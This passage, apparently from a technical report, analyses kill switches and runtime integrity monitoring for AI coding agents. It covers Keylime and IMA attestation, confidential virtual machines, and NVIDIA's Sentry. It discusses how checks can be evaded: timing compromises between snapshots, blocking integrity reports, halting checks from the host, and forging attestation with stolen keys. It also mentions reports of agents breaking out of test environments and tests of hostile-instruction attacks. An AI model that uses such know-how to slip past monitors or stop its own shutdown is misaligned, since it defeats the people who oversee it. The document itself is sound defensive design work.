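The window is longer if the company lets a 300-second credential expire instead of revoking it. When the verdict arrives, the credential has between zero and 300 seconds left, or 150 on average, and this remaining time replaces p. The average window becomes 30 + 1 + 150 = 181 seconds, and the longest becomes 361. These figures assume the server renews each credential just as it expires. If the server renews it halfway through its life, the credential always has at least 150 seconds left, and the average window rises to 256 seconds.

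An attacker can also delay the stop by blocking the integrity reports. A dead man's switch set to twice the checking interval fires 120 seconds after the last report. If the attacker starts blocking reports at the moment of compromise, the session continues for an average of 92 seconds and at most 122.

The table converts these delays into actions for an agent that acts once every three seconds.

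| How access ends | Average window | Actions | Longest window | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation after a failed check | 33 s | 11 | 63 s | 21 |
| Non-renewal of a 120-second credential | 91 s | 30 | 181 s | 60 |
| Dead man's switch after the attacker blocks the evidence | 92 s | 31 | 122 s | 41 |
| Non-renewal of a 300-second credential | 181 s | 60 | 361 s | 120 |

The agent's pace is limited mainly by its model, but an attacker using the agent's token has no such limit. A script that sends 100 requests a second could send 3,300 in 33 seconds. Ending the session sooner reduces how much an attacker can copy or damage, but a few seconds may be enough to steal a password.

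The value of p also differs between services. If the repository server rejects the token within two seconds but the database takes ten minutes to close an open connection, the database stays exposed for more than ten minutes. The formula does not apply if a compromised kernel supplies false measurements that pass every check, because the window then stays open until something else ends the session.

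### How short the interval can be

In *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud* (2016), Keylime's developers Schear, Cable and colleagues aimed from the start to react to integrity violations within one second. Their system detected a violation in as little as 110 milliseconds. They noted that the delay depends on how often the verifier requests evidence. AEGIS's delay later varied with its reporting interval in the same way.

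The 110 milliseconds probably did not include a signature from a physical TPM. Schear and colleagues wrote that a physical TPM could take more than 500 milliseconds to produce one, and they designed Keylime to work with virtual TPMs as well. At that speed, a chip could handle at most two checks a second. The verifier could process up to 2,500 quotes a second, enough to check 150,000 servers once a minute.

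Measuring files also takes time, but most of that time does not depend on the interval between checks, because IMA hashes a file when a program opens it. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel, which opens many files, with IMA set to measure all of them, and saw no noticeable slowdown. However, Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* warns that measuring large numbers of files might significantly affect performance. A company could measure the slowdown for its own coding agent by timing a full test run with IMA on and off.

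In MITRE's draft, Spina and colleagues recommend checking the runtime layer every 60 seconds by default. They require the interval to be adjustable, since a suitable value depends on the system. In a factory, for example, a check must not delay the software that controls the machinery, and checking more than once per control cycle adds no security. Each system must also publish its current interval so that a repository server can work out how old a PASS might be. A FAIL cancels every earlier statement that the machine was compliant, including those that have not expired.

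The draft also recommends on-demand checks, which a relying party can request between scheduled ones. These could protect the coding agent's riskiest actions. Before accepting a push to the live application, the repository server could request a new check and hold the push until the verdict arrives. The push would take about a second longer, but a program that altered the agent 20 seconds earlier could not use the rest of the minute to publish code. Ordinary reads could still rely on the scheduled checks.

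### Compromises that end before the next check

Snapshot checks examine only the present state of the machine. Suppose an attacker changes one of the kernel's tables, copies the repository token and restores the table six seconds later. A snapshot check finds the change only if it runs during those six seconds. With one check every 60 seconds, the probability of that is 6/60, or 10%. Even if the attacker did this ten times at random moments, there would be a 35% chance that the checks missed all ten changes.

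Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik point out in *ERASMUS* that if a small unattended device produces attestation measurements only when a verifier requests them, malware can enter and leave between two requests. They propose that the device measure itself without waiting for a request. More frequent measurements make malware more likely to be detected, but it can still enter and leave between them.

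If checks run on a fixed schedule, an attacker who knows when the next one is due can avoid it every time. The company could instead run one check at a random moment within each minute. That restores the chance of detection to about 10%, but it raises the average wait for a check from 30 to 35 seconds and the longest possible wait from one minute to almost two.

An append-only log avoids this problem. If the attacker runs an unapproved program that IMA's rules cover, the next check will find its entry even if the program finished in a fraction of a second and deleted itself. The attacker may have copied the token by then, but ending the session is still worthwhile because it makes the copy useless.

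Tests in *TPM-Attest* (2026), which describes a system for detecting cheating in video games on Linux, confirmed that IMA's log does not record code injected into a program that is already running. To catch such changes, the company has to rely on snapshots or monitoring the program's behaviour.

### Software updates that look like attacks

A routine update can make a healthy machine fail its integrity check, because the update replaces approved files with new versions whose hashes may not be on the approved list yet. The verifier correctly flags these files as unapproved, even though nobody has attacked the machine.

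Ruffin, Wang and colleagues showed by experiment that unexpected operating-system updates could make healthy machines fail attestation, according to Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues in *PRA-TLS* (2026). In the same work, a case study of Keylime titled *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (2025), Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let an attacker escape detection by IMA. They responded by generating the policy dynamically instead of relying on a fixed list, but Sasaki and colleagues point out that this still depends on continuous online monitoring.

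An older experiment gives an idea of how many files updates can change. *SLEUTH* (2018), which describes an attack detector that analyses audit logs rather than attestation evidence, reports on four Ubuntu servers monitored over several days. The servers received four security updates, and an upgrade on one of them changed 110 software packages. Several thousand program and script files changed in that time. With a fixed list of approved hashes, any of those files could have caused a failure when a program first opened it.

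SLEUTH raised no alarms when the new files ran, because it had a rule to trust files that Ubuntu's package manager had installed through the standard update commands. A similar rule would prevent many false alarms on the coding agent's server, but it would also apply to a malicious package installed the same way.

A safer method is to approve the new files before installing them. Keylime provides a tool that can build a list of approved hashes from the repositories where a Linux distribution publishes its packages, although this can take a long time. The company would have to turn off automatic updates and release each update only after the verifier has the new list. The sub-agent that updates libraries would need to follow the same procedure, or installing an update could end its own session. While a server waits for a security update, it still has the flaw the update would fix.

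Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* recommends creating the list on a computer that is permanently isolated from the internet. This protects the list from tampering, but somebody has to carry each new package to that computer, which adds to the delay.

The company can instead configure Keylime to ignore certain files or folders. Red Hat notes that IMA still measures the excluded files, so an investigator could find them in the log later. But a change to an excluded file will not end the session.

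Faults in the attestation software can also cause false alarms. According to Red Hat, an earlier version of Keylime's verifier misread the IMA log when a machine opened many measured files in quick succession, and the machine then failed attestation. Red Hat fixed the fault in version 6.5.2. A coding agent that runs a large test suite opens files in this way. Version 7.12.0 of Keylime's registrar could not read database entries created by earlier versions. As a result, the Keylime program on monitored machines failed when it tried to register, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). An upgrade to the kill switch could therefore end healthy sessions even if nothing on the agents' own servers had changed.

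### A thousand hosts checked every minute

Even a very low error rate causes regular interruptions in a large fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 hosts, each running one agent session, and checks every host once a minute. That is 1.44 million checks a day. If one check in a million fails by mistake, the kill switch ends an average of 1.44 healthy sessions a day, or about 526 a year.

If attackers compromised one of these hosts each year and the check detected it, only one failure in about 527 would indicate a real compromise. Staff who investigated each failure would almost always find nothing, and they might start restoring access without investigating or switch off the automatic stop.

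Checking every second instead of every minute would cut the average exposure window from 33 seconds to 3.5, but would end about 86 healthy sessions a day if the error rate per check stayed the same. The best interval therefore depends on the error rate, which a company can measure by running the checks for several weeks without letting them end any sessions.

An average of 1.44 a day can also mislead, because false failures often come in groups. If an unapproved update reaches the whole fleet at once, all 1,000 sessions could end within about a minute. The company can limit this by updating ten hosts first and waiting for them to pass several checks. Running a few important agents on hosts with a different update schedule would also help.

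### Failures that an attacker causes

An attacker may be able to stop the company's agents without taking control of them, by making healthy machines look compromised so that the kill switch ends the agents' sessions.

Someone with limited access to one server might trigger the kill switch by causing an unapproved file to enter that server's log, though this would normally affect only that server. A larger outage could come from the services that all the servers share. If a dead man's switch is set to 120 seconds, an attacker who overloads the network or the verifier for a little over two minutes could end every session in the fleet. Removing entries from the approved list could have the same effect.

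The publisher that sends out the verdicts is another shared weak point. It can declare a FAIL when a host goes silent, so an attacker who controlled it could falsely report that a host had gone silent. Spina and colleagues propose recording the verifier's results in a public log that nobody can rewrite. Comparing the publisher's messages with this log would reveal the false report, but probably only after the sessions had ended.

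Letting agents keep their access when evidence is missing would avoid these outages, but the kill switch would no longer fail closed. A better defence is to make the shared services harder to disable. The company can run several verifiers in different places, give them a separate network, and require two people to approve changes to the list of reference values.

The access service can also respond differently when many hosts fail together. If 200 hosts fail within a minute, a faulty update or a broken verifier is more likely than 200 separate break-ins. The service could then suspend the sessions instead of ending them, and call a person. It should not ignore the failures, because an attacker could create many false ones to hide a real compromise.

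### Repeat checks and graded responses

Repeating a failed check can filter out momentary errors. If each check had a one-in-a-million chance of failing by mistake, and the errors were independent, the 1,000-host fleet would have two mistaken failures in a row about once every 1,900 years. But real errors are often not independent. For example, a file missing from the approved list will fail both checks.

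The next table compares several responses, again with a check every 60 seconds, one second for the verdict and two seconds to withdraw access. It assumes a person takes ten minutes to decide.

| Response to a failed check | Average window | Longest window | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke access at once | 33 s | 63 s | The session ends |
| Repeat the check at once, then revoke | 34 s | 64 s | The session ends if the error persists |
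| Wait for the next scheduled check, then revoke | 93 s | 123 s | The session ends if the error lasts a minute |
| Ask a person, then revoke | 633 s | 663 s | Somebody spends time investigating |
| Suspend access at once, then investigate | 33 s | 63 s | The session pauses |

Repeating a failed check immediately adds only a second, so it is usually better than waiting for the next scheduled check. However, it is risky when the check uses a snapshot. If the first check catches an attacker who has changed a kernel table for six seconds, the attacker may restore the table before the second check, which would then pass a machine that had been compromised. This can't happen with an append-only log, because the suspicious entry is still there at the second check.

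The right response depends on why the check failed. If the evidence arrived late or incomplete, repeating the check can show whether the network caused the failure. If sound evidence shows an altered kernel, the company should revoke access immediately and should not restore it just because a later check passes. If the log contains an unfamiliar file, the access service can look up the file's hash in the vendor's latest packages. A match suggests that the company installed an update before approving it.

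MITRE's draft allows for some of these differences by letting the company choose ALERT instead of FAIL for runtime evidence. After an ALERT, the exposure window stays open until a person acts or a later check returns FAIL. ALERT is therefore reasonable for an unusual but harmless-looking connection, but it would be a poor choice for an unknown program on a server that holds database credentials.

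Suspending access is often the best compromise for the coding agent. The repository server and the database stop accepting the session's tokens but don't cancel them, so the session can continue if the failed check turns out to be a false alarm. The suspension has to cover credentials and open connections as well as the agent's processes. The agent may still have to repeat work that was half finished when its connections closed. An agent that runs a service people depend on at every moment needs a safe state to fall back on, even during a short suspension.

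## Checks protected by the processor or a hypervisor

If the server's kernel supplies false measurements, every check passes, no matter how often it runs. The check has to be able to examine the server's memory while running where the kernel cannot alter it. Hypervisors and recent processors make this possible by preventing the kernel from accessing part of the machine's memory.

### A hypervisor beneath the kernel

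When a program in a virtual machine reads memory, the processor translates the address twice. The kernel inside the virtual machine, called the guest kernel, controls one translation. The hypervisor controls the other and can use it to restrict how each page (a block of memory, usually four kilobytes) is used. It can make the pages that contain the guest kernel's code read-only and block kernel code from running from any other page. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel cannot lift these restrictions.

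A hypervisor can also examine the guest kernel from outside the virtual machine. *RealmEye* (2026) traces this technique, called virtual machine introspection, to a 2003 proposal by Garfinkel and Rosenblum. The inspection software reads the virtual machine's memory and registers directly, so it can search the kernel's own records for a hidden process instead of relying on the kernel's list of processes. An intruder inside the virtual machine cannot see the inspection software, even with full control of the guest kernel.

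Phones and small devices can do something similar without a hypervisor. SPROBES, one of the systems that Mao and Chang reviewed for PDRIMA, uses the protected area of an Arm processor to guard the main kernel's code by intercepting sensitive instructions.

Making code read-only does not protect the kernel's data, which has to keep changing. Whoever controls the hypervisor can also read, change or halt the check. On a server rented from a cloud provider, that includes the provider and anyone who has broken into its hypervisor.

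### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) address that problem by keeping out the software that runs the machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this hardware for AI agents, lists TEEs that enclose a single process, a whole virtual machine or a region of an accelerator, among others.

Intel's SGX creates process enclaves, which protect part of one program. The kernel schedules the enclave and carries its messages but cannot read its memory. If the policy program on the coding agent's server ran in an enclave, a compromised kernel could no longer add an altered program's hash to the approved list. But the policy program would still get file contents and process lists from that kernel, which could falsify them.

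A confidential virtual machine encloses a complete operating system and its programs. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is part of its Confidential Compute Architecture. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can never read. The processor also encrypts the contents of its registers whenever the hypervisor takes over.

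Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from swapping one page for another. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of who owns each physical page and where it should appear. Suppose a policy check keeps its list of approved hashes at address A, and a compromised hypervisor wants it to read something else:

1. The table shows that physical page X belongs at address A and that the virtual machine has accepted it.
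2. The hypervisor assigns page Y to address A instead. The processor automatically marks Y as not yet accepted, and only the virtual machine can change that mark.
3. When the policy check reads address A, the processor finds the mark and raises an exception.
4. The virtual machine shuts down or enters a safe state. It must not accept page Y, because the hypervisor could then switch between the two pages unnoticed.

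A separate security processor on the same chip hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report for remote verifiers. The owner can also supply a signed copy of the expected hash in advance, so that the virtual machine starts only if its contents match. Like a TPM's boot measurements, the hash does not reflect software loaded later or a compromise after startup.

### The agent's own kernel

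A confidential virtual machine protects programs from the host's kernel but not from its own guest kernel. If the company runs the coding agent and its policy check in the same confidential virtual machine, both depend on that guest kernel. An agent that can run arbitrary commands might find a flaw in the kernel, take control of it and rewrite the policy check. The encryption would keep working, and a new report from the security processor would still show the approved starting state.

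The table shows who can interfere with a check in each position. It assumes that the hardware and its firmware work as designed and that the check's own code has no exploitable flaw.

| Where the check runs | Who can read or change it | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary program on the host | The host's kernel | The host's kernel |
| In a hypervisor below an ordinary virtual machine | Whoever controls the hypervisor | Whoever controls the hypervisor |
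| In a process enclave | Only code in the enclave | The kernel it runs under, and any hypervisor below |
| In the agent's confidential virtual machine, under the same kernel | The guest kernel | The guest kernel or the host |
| At a higher privilege level in the agent's confidential virtual machine | Only code at that level | The host; the guest kernel can also avoid calling it |
| In a separate confidential virtual machine | Only software in that virtual machine | The host |

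### Higher privilege levels

SEV-SNP can divide a confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels, numbered from 0 (the highest) to 3. Each memory page has separate permissions for each level. Software can grant permissions to a lower level but cannot raise its own. A small service module can run at level 0 while the guest kernel runs at level 2, without access to the module's memory. According to Asad and colleagues, some deployments instead run the whole guest operating system at level 0. An attacker who exploits the kernel then has the highest privilege. Intel's TDX has a comparable feature, called partitioning, in which a trusted supervisor runs other virtual machines inside the protected one.

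Level 0 can hold a virtual TPM that a compromised hypervisor cannot falsify. In *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, Narayanan, Almási and colleagues (2023) built a prototype with Keylime that runs the TPM there, out of reach of both the host and the guest kernel. The TPM starts with a new identity each time the machine boots, so the provider has no stored state to tamper with. AMD's signed report includes a hash of the virtual TPM's key, which links the TPM's quotes to genuine hardware. This design protects measurements after they reach the TPM, but the guest kernel still supplies most of those taken after startup.

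An inspector at level 0 can collect some of that evidence itself. *RealmEye* describes a system called 00SEVen that puts the inspector inside a confidential virtual machine, because encryption prevents a hypervisor from inspecting the machine from outside. From level 0, the inspector reads the guest kernel's process list and checks the table that directs system calls. A client on another machine can request these checks, so the company could use the results to end a session.

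*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) goes further and uses level 0 to decide which programs may run. When a program or shared library is about to become executable, code in the guest kernel sends a request to a monitor at level 0. The monitor reads the program from memory, hashes it, compares the hash with a signed policy and replies with a decision. It also records the event in a log tied to a virtual TPM.

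With enforcement on, a 4-kilobyte program took 11% longer to start, but a one-megabyte program took about nine times as long because the monitor had more code to hash. Loading 16 shared libraries took about two and a half times as long. A slower start would hardly matter for an agent that runs for hours, but it might for a test suite that launches thousands of programs.

The design protects the decider better than the sensor or the actuator. Mao and Chang rely on the guest kernel to forward each request faithfully and to carry out the decision. A compromised guest kernel could run an unapproved program without sending a request. VMPL-KMI, an earlier system they discuss, has a stronger actuator for the kernel's add-on modules. It hashes each module when it loads, then uses page permissions to stop the guest kernel from changing the module's code.

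### Two virtual machines

A company can give the policy check its own confidential virtual machine so that it doesn't share a kernel with the agent. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) does this with OpenShell, the NVIDIA runtime that keeps an agent's real credentials in a supervisor. The agent, its tools and its sub-agents run in one confidential virtual machine, and the supervisor runs in another.

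The agent's virtual machine has no network card or disk of its own. Its only links to the outside are a network connection and a file system that the supervisor's virtual machine provides. Trusted firmware lets the agent's virtual machine share memory only with the supervisor's, and neither the agent's kernel nor the host can change that rule. Even if an attacker controls the agent's kernel, each file request and new connection must still pass the supervisor's policy.

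This also makes the supervisor a good actuator. If the coding agent's server fails an integrity check, the supervisor can refuse every further request, even if the agent's kernel doesn't carry out an order to kill the process. The agent could keep computing but could no longer push code or query the database.

The supervisor can also send its records to an append-only ledger outside the machine. It opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger confirms the record. An attacker who later compromises the supervisor as well can add false entries but cannot erase the confirmed ones.

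On 12 agent tasks, the average completion time rose from 85.7 seconds with everything in one virtual machine to 91.4 seconds with two virtual machines, and to 95.0 seconds with the ledger. The increase was modest because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. No commercial processor with Arm's protected virtual machines was available, so a development board imitated them in software. The security argument is based on an analysis of the design. Versions for AMD and Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation.

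A misled agent can still do harm within the policy, as it can with OpenShell alone. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorised services from their guarantees.

### A service that signs each action

The company can make this separation part of every important action. Suppose the repository server accepts a push from the coding agent only with a signature from a policy service, which runs in its own confidential virtual machine and holds the only copy of the signing key. A push would go as follows:

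1. When the policy service starts, it creates the key inside its virtual machine and requests a signed hardware report that includes a hash of the matching public key. A verifier checks the report and registers the public key with the repository server.
2. The agent asks to push a commit. The repository server replies with a nonce and allows five seconds for a signature.
3. The agent sends the policy service the nonce, the commit's hash and the name of the branch.
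4. The policy service checks that its rules allow the push and asks the verifier for a new integrity verdict on the agent's machine.
5. If both checks pass, the policy service signs the nonce, the hash and the branch name together.
6. The repository server checks the signature, the details and the time, then accepts the push once.

An attacker who controls the agent's kernel can request signatures but can't copy the key. They also can't reuse a signature for another commit, because each signature covers a specific commit's hash. After a failed integrity check, the policy service stops signing for that session. The design also avoids a leak that Abdollahi and colleagues warn about, in which an outside service accidentally includes the caller's credential in its reply.

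The policy service can't distinguish an attacker's permitted request from a legitimate one. If the agent's kernel keeps supplying false measurements that pass the integrity check, the attacker can keep getting signatures for pushes that the rules allow. The company could limit the damage by capping the number of pushes per hour or requiring a person's approval for pushes to the live branch.

### When the host halts the check

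The host cannot read the signing key, but it can stop the policy service from running, because confidential virtual machines still depend on the host for processor time, memory and usually network access. As Asad and colleagues put it, no design can guarantee availability against someone "who controls the power switch".

A check at a higher privilege level has the same weakness. The guest kernel may have to ask the hypervisor to switch levels, as *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes. The hypervisor could return control to the guest kernel without running the check. AMD's design includes a flag that the guest kernel sets and only the code at level 0 clears. If the flag is still set afterwards, an uncompromised guest kernel can detect that the check did not run and try again.

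A halted check is tolerable for the signing service because the repository server fails closed, rejecting any push if no valid signature arrives within five seconds. If the host pauses the policy service, cuts its network connection or discards the verifier's reply, the push fails. This disrupts the agent's work, as switching off the machine would, but does not give the host access to the repository.

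If the agent could instead push freely until the policy service sent an order to stop, the host could keep the session running by blocking that order. Encryption and attestation would not prevent this, because the host could block the order without reading or changing anything in the policy service. The agent should therefore lose access when permission does not arrive, as with a dead man's switch.

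The repository server must also refuse unsigned pushes. If it still accepts the agent's old token as a backup, an attacker who has copied that token can stop the policy service and push with the token instead. An administrator might allow such a backup after an outage has kept everyone from working.

### The Trusted Agent Platform

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) applies privilege levels to Omega, a system that runs many agents. A separate confidential virtual machine for each agent would start slowly and use a lot of memory, so Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them with its Trusted Agent Platform.

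| Privilege level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| 0 | A monitor that sets the other levels' permissions and provides a virtual TPM |
| 1 | The Trusted Agent Platform, which handles storage, networking and the graphics processor, and an orchestrator that starts agents and enforces policy |
| 2 | The agents and the model service, each in its own sandbox |

An agent cannot use the network directly. To call a tool or contact another agent, it sends a request to the orchestrator, which checks the destination, function and arguments against a policy. The policy can limit how often the agent uses a tool or require the user's approval. The platform can also delete an agent's sandbox, and a company could set this to happen when an integrity check fails.

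Attesting everything for every action would be slow. Measuring and attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega therefore saves the measurements of unchanging components. Adding new measurements for each task's input and output takes about 0.2 seconds. A kill switch could not rely on the saved measurements alone, because they do not reflect later changes.

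Bodea and colleagues tested five types of attack that used hostile instructions to misdirect the agent. Between 90% and 100% of attempts succeeded without a policy and none succeeded with one, although blocking one of the five types depended on the user refusing a suspicious request. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a request to the model. The policy only partly restored the agent's usefulness. The best model made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal conditions, 71% under attack without the policy and 81% with it.

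The tested prototype did not use the privilege levels or the trusted boot process. The results show that the policies blocked the chosen attacks, but not that the policy engine would withstand an agent that took over a kernel. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to task time. That estimate is plausible because each round trip took about a hundredth of a millisecond and agents made few calls.

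The amount of software at level 1 is a bigger concern. The Trusted Agent Platform runs Linux and a Python orchestrator there, and both are far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that the software be small enough to verify completely. An attacker who broke out of an agent's sandbox into level 1 could rewrite the policies for every agent on the machine. The attacker could not erase what the virtual TPM at level 0 had already recorded, but the company would need another way to detect the break-in and cut off access.

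### Attesting the graphics processor

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. A standard confidential virtual machine does not protect that memory, so a compromised hypervisor could read the agent's prompts or alter the model. A confidential GPU, such as NVIDIA's H100 in its confidential mode, extends the protection to that memory.

In Omega, the platform asks for a signed report from the GPU before using the GPU. The report shows that the GPU is genuine, which firmware it runs and whether confidential mode is available. The GPU and the virtual machine then agree on encryption keys for the data passing between them, and the GPU rejects requests from anywhere else, including the host.

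A verifier must also confirm that the report comes from the GPU that the agent's virtual machine uses. Otherwise, an attacker could present a good report from another GPU. Omega puts a hash of the GPU's report, the verifier's nonce and a hash of the connection's public key into the report that AMD's security processor signs for the virtual machine, so the verifier can check them together.

The GPU's report does not identify the model, so Omega hashes the model's files separately. Confidential mode reduced the text generated per second by less than 3%, but increased the delay before the first word from 23 milliseconds to about 31.

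The AI company that runs the coding agent's model would have to supply the reports. The agent could refuse to send a prompt without valid reports, but this would protect only its exchange with the model.

### Physical attacks and attestation keys

All these designs depend on the processor's attestation key, which signs the hardware reports. An attacker who extracts the key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection, and the verifier will accept it. Software flaws have exposed such keys before. According to Narayanan and colleagues, researchers extracted the keys of Intel's SGX, which made it possible to forge reports. Narayanan and colleagues also warn that TDX relies on long-lived keys whose theft could affect millions of devices.

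AMD's signing keys are designed to be more limited. Each depends on a secret in one chip and on the firmware version, so a key stolen from old firmware cannot sign for a newer version. Asad and colleagues report that researchers used only software to extract the underlying secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips. AMD fixed the flaw they used, but someone who already has the secret from one of these chips can forge reports for any firmware version. A verifier that requires the latest firmware would not detect the forgery.

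Since 2025, researchers have also published practical attacks on current TEEs that require physically tampering with a server's memory or its connection to the processor. AMD doesn't design its TEEs to resist invasive physical attacks, but it has responded to some. Its firmware now checks at startup for memory that appears at more than one address, which one group of attacks relies on. The attestation report shows whether this check finished. AMD continues to track other physical attacks in its security advisories.

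A company should require that check, but it does not protect against a stolen key, because an attacker with the key can forge a report showing that the check finished. The cryptography also does not remove the need to trust whoever has physical access to the server. A company using a cloud provider may distrust the hypervisor, but it still has to trust the provider's staff not to tamper with running machines.

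The company can make a stolen key less useful by recording which chip is in each server and accepting reports only from those chips. The verifier would then reject a report signed with a key from any other chip, even if AMD's certificate chain validates the key. Some cloud providers use an alternative AMD key that hides the chip's identity, which would rule out this check. The verifier should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates, though a key appears there only after someone discovers the theft.

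## Enforcement from separate hardware

A trusted execution environment can hide a policy check from the host, but the host can still stop the check from running. A second processor with its own memory and operating system can run the check without relying on the host. If the host's network traffic also has to pass through this processor, the processor can keep inspecting and blocking traffic after an attacker has taken over the host's kernel.

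### A second computer inside the server

NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a recent DPU, has 64 processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and a 512-gigabyte drive, according to WWT, an IT services company that works with NVIDIA. The host's kernel passes each outgoing packet to the card, which forwards or blocks it. The kernel ordinarily cannot change the card's memory or end the programs running on the card.

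NVIDIA argues that security services on the card therefore keep working when the host is compromised, and the architecture supports that claim. Its claim that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the card's policies is too strong, because "hardware enforcement" here mostly means software running on separate hardware. NVIDIA calls Sentry, its system for monitoring agents, a "security software framework". The card's circuits can apply simple rules, such as dropping every packet for a certain address, but reading a request to a language model or searching the host's memory requires programs on the card's processors. Those programs may contain mistakes, and they constantly process data that an attacker may have written.

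The card also runs far too much software to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify all of it. But it doesn't run the agent or the scripts the agent writes, so an attacker has fewer ways to compromise it.

The company also has to close the routes from the host to the card. NVIDIA's BlueField documentation describes a zero-trust mode that stops host administrators from accessing the card through the host. Without that mode, an attacker with administrator rights on the host might be able to reconfigure the card.

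### The parts of Sentry

NVIDIA (2026) introduced Sentry on September 28, after several AI companies reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. Sentry is an optional part of a reference design that also includes the OpenShell sandbox, and it needs supported hardware. Agents in that design run on NVIDIA's Vera processors, which can reach the model only through a BlueField-4 card. Sentry uses several programs from DOCA, NVIDIA's software for these cards.

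| Program | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| DOCA Tower | Traffic between the agent and its model, tools and other services | Allow or refuse a request |
| DOCA Argus | The host's memory | Report events and alerts |
| DOCA Vault | Requests for files on networked storage | Allow or refuse a request |
| DOCA Flow | Network packets | Allow or drop a packet |

Tower is a proxy, a program that receives traffic and passes it on. It inspects the agent's requests and the replies. According to an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA published with its description of Sentry, Tower decrypts the agent's traffic on the card, so it can read each request and check it against the company's rules before forwarding it. The summary also mentions AI models that look for changes in the agent's behaviour, either while Tower holds the request or separately.

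Blocking the path to the model stops the agent from getting new actions, but it does not stop an attacker who already controls the host. To stop the attacker, the card also has to block the host's connections to the repository, the database and everything else.

### One failed check, from the card to the stop

Suppose the company moves the coding agent to a server with a BlueField-4 card. The agent runs in a container, a package that holds a program and its files but shares the host's kernel. An attacker takes over the kernel and replaces the compiled program that runs the tests. The attacker then uses the kernel to hide the change from any monitor on the host.

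NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes an alert that fits this case. If the company has connected the parts, the response could go as follows:

1. At its next scan, Argus reads the host's memory from the card and finds the test runner among the running programs.
2. Argus compares the program's hash with the hashes of the programs in the original container image. They differ, so it issues a high-severity alert called "Foreign Binary Executed", which identifies the process and the container.
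3. The card sends the alert to the company's security platform, which looks up the agent session in that container.
4. The platform orders the card to block the container's traffic. Tower stops forwarding requests to the model, and Flow drops any other packets.
5. Vault refuses the container's requests for files on networked storage.
6. The company's access service revokes the session's credentials, which covers any copies on other machines.

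The altered program is still running on the host at the end, so it can keep damaging local files.

Several of these steps depend on settings. Argus does not send its alerts anywhere by default, so this one would stay in a log on the card unless someone changed the configuration. WWT says the company can program the card's network controls to stop traffic after a detection. In its summary of Sentry, NVIDIA mentions policies based on container hashes and process integrity, which could allow the decision to be made on the card, without an outside platform. In either case, somebody has to write the rule that triggers a stop after an alert.

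The coding agent would also trigger this alert whenever it ran a program it had just compiled, which is the same problem it poses for IMA. But a changed Python script might not trigger the alert, because the running program is the Python interpreter, whose hash would still match the approved one.

### Containment "in milliseconds"

According to NVIDIA, Sentry quarantines and stops an agent "in milliseconds" when it tries to leave its software boundary. The announcement includes no supporting measurements and does not define the point from which the time is measured. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) and Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* both attribute the figure to NVIDIA and cite no independent test.

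Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an adversarial test that NVIDIA ran on OpenShell. Agents spent 12 sessions, nine hours in total, trying to gain write access to a protected code repository, and none wrote to it. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal, which OpenShell then rejected. The test did not measure how quickly Sentry can stop an agent or how well Sentry works when the host is compromised.

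The figure is plausible for a request that passes through Tower. The request has already reached the card, so Tower only has to withhold it, and the exposure window may be zero. But Argus has to find an altered program on the host before the card can block its traffic, and it pauses between scans for a time the company sets. If that pause is one second and the card needs five milliseconds to block the traffic, the average window is about half a second, plus the time the scan takes. NVIDIA says its cards detect threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only methods that install nothing on the host, but a ratio alone is not enough to calculate the window.

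A useful independent test would compromise a server's kernel, record the time from the compromise to the last packet that left, and repeat this with different scan intervals. It would also count how many healthy agents Sentry stopped.

Even an immediate block at the card does not stop an attacker from using a token copied to another computer. Help Net Security reports that ServiceNow, a business-software company, has connected its AI Passport product to NVIDIA's design. According to NVIDIA, the report says, it can revoke an agent's access within seconds. For a stolen token, this revocation time matters more than Sentry's millisecond response time.

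### What Sentry can miss

Argus runs on BlueField-3 or later cards and supports Linux systems. NVIDIA has tested it only with hypervisors based on Linux's KVM. If the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, the encryption that stops the hypervisor from reading the agent's memory normally stops the card too. The company running the agent may therefore have to choose between hiding that memory from the host and letting Argus inspect it.

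The company can cap the number of processes, threads, open files and kernel modules (code added to a running kernel) that Argus examines. Argus reports when it reaches a cap, and the company should treat that report as a failed check, because anything beyond the cap may go unexamined. The company also needs to review which findings count as alerts. For example, NVIDIA classifies loading a new kernel module as an ordinary event, although attackers can use modules to alter a kernel.

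Argus helps with one gap in IMA, which misses changes to a program's code in memory. Argus can issue an alert when an area of memory becomes executable. Programs in JavaScript and some other languages routinely create executable memory, so this alert would need tuning before it could end a session.

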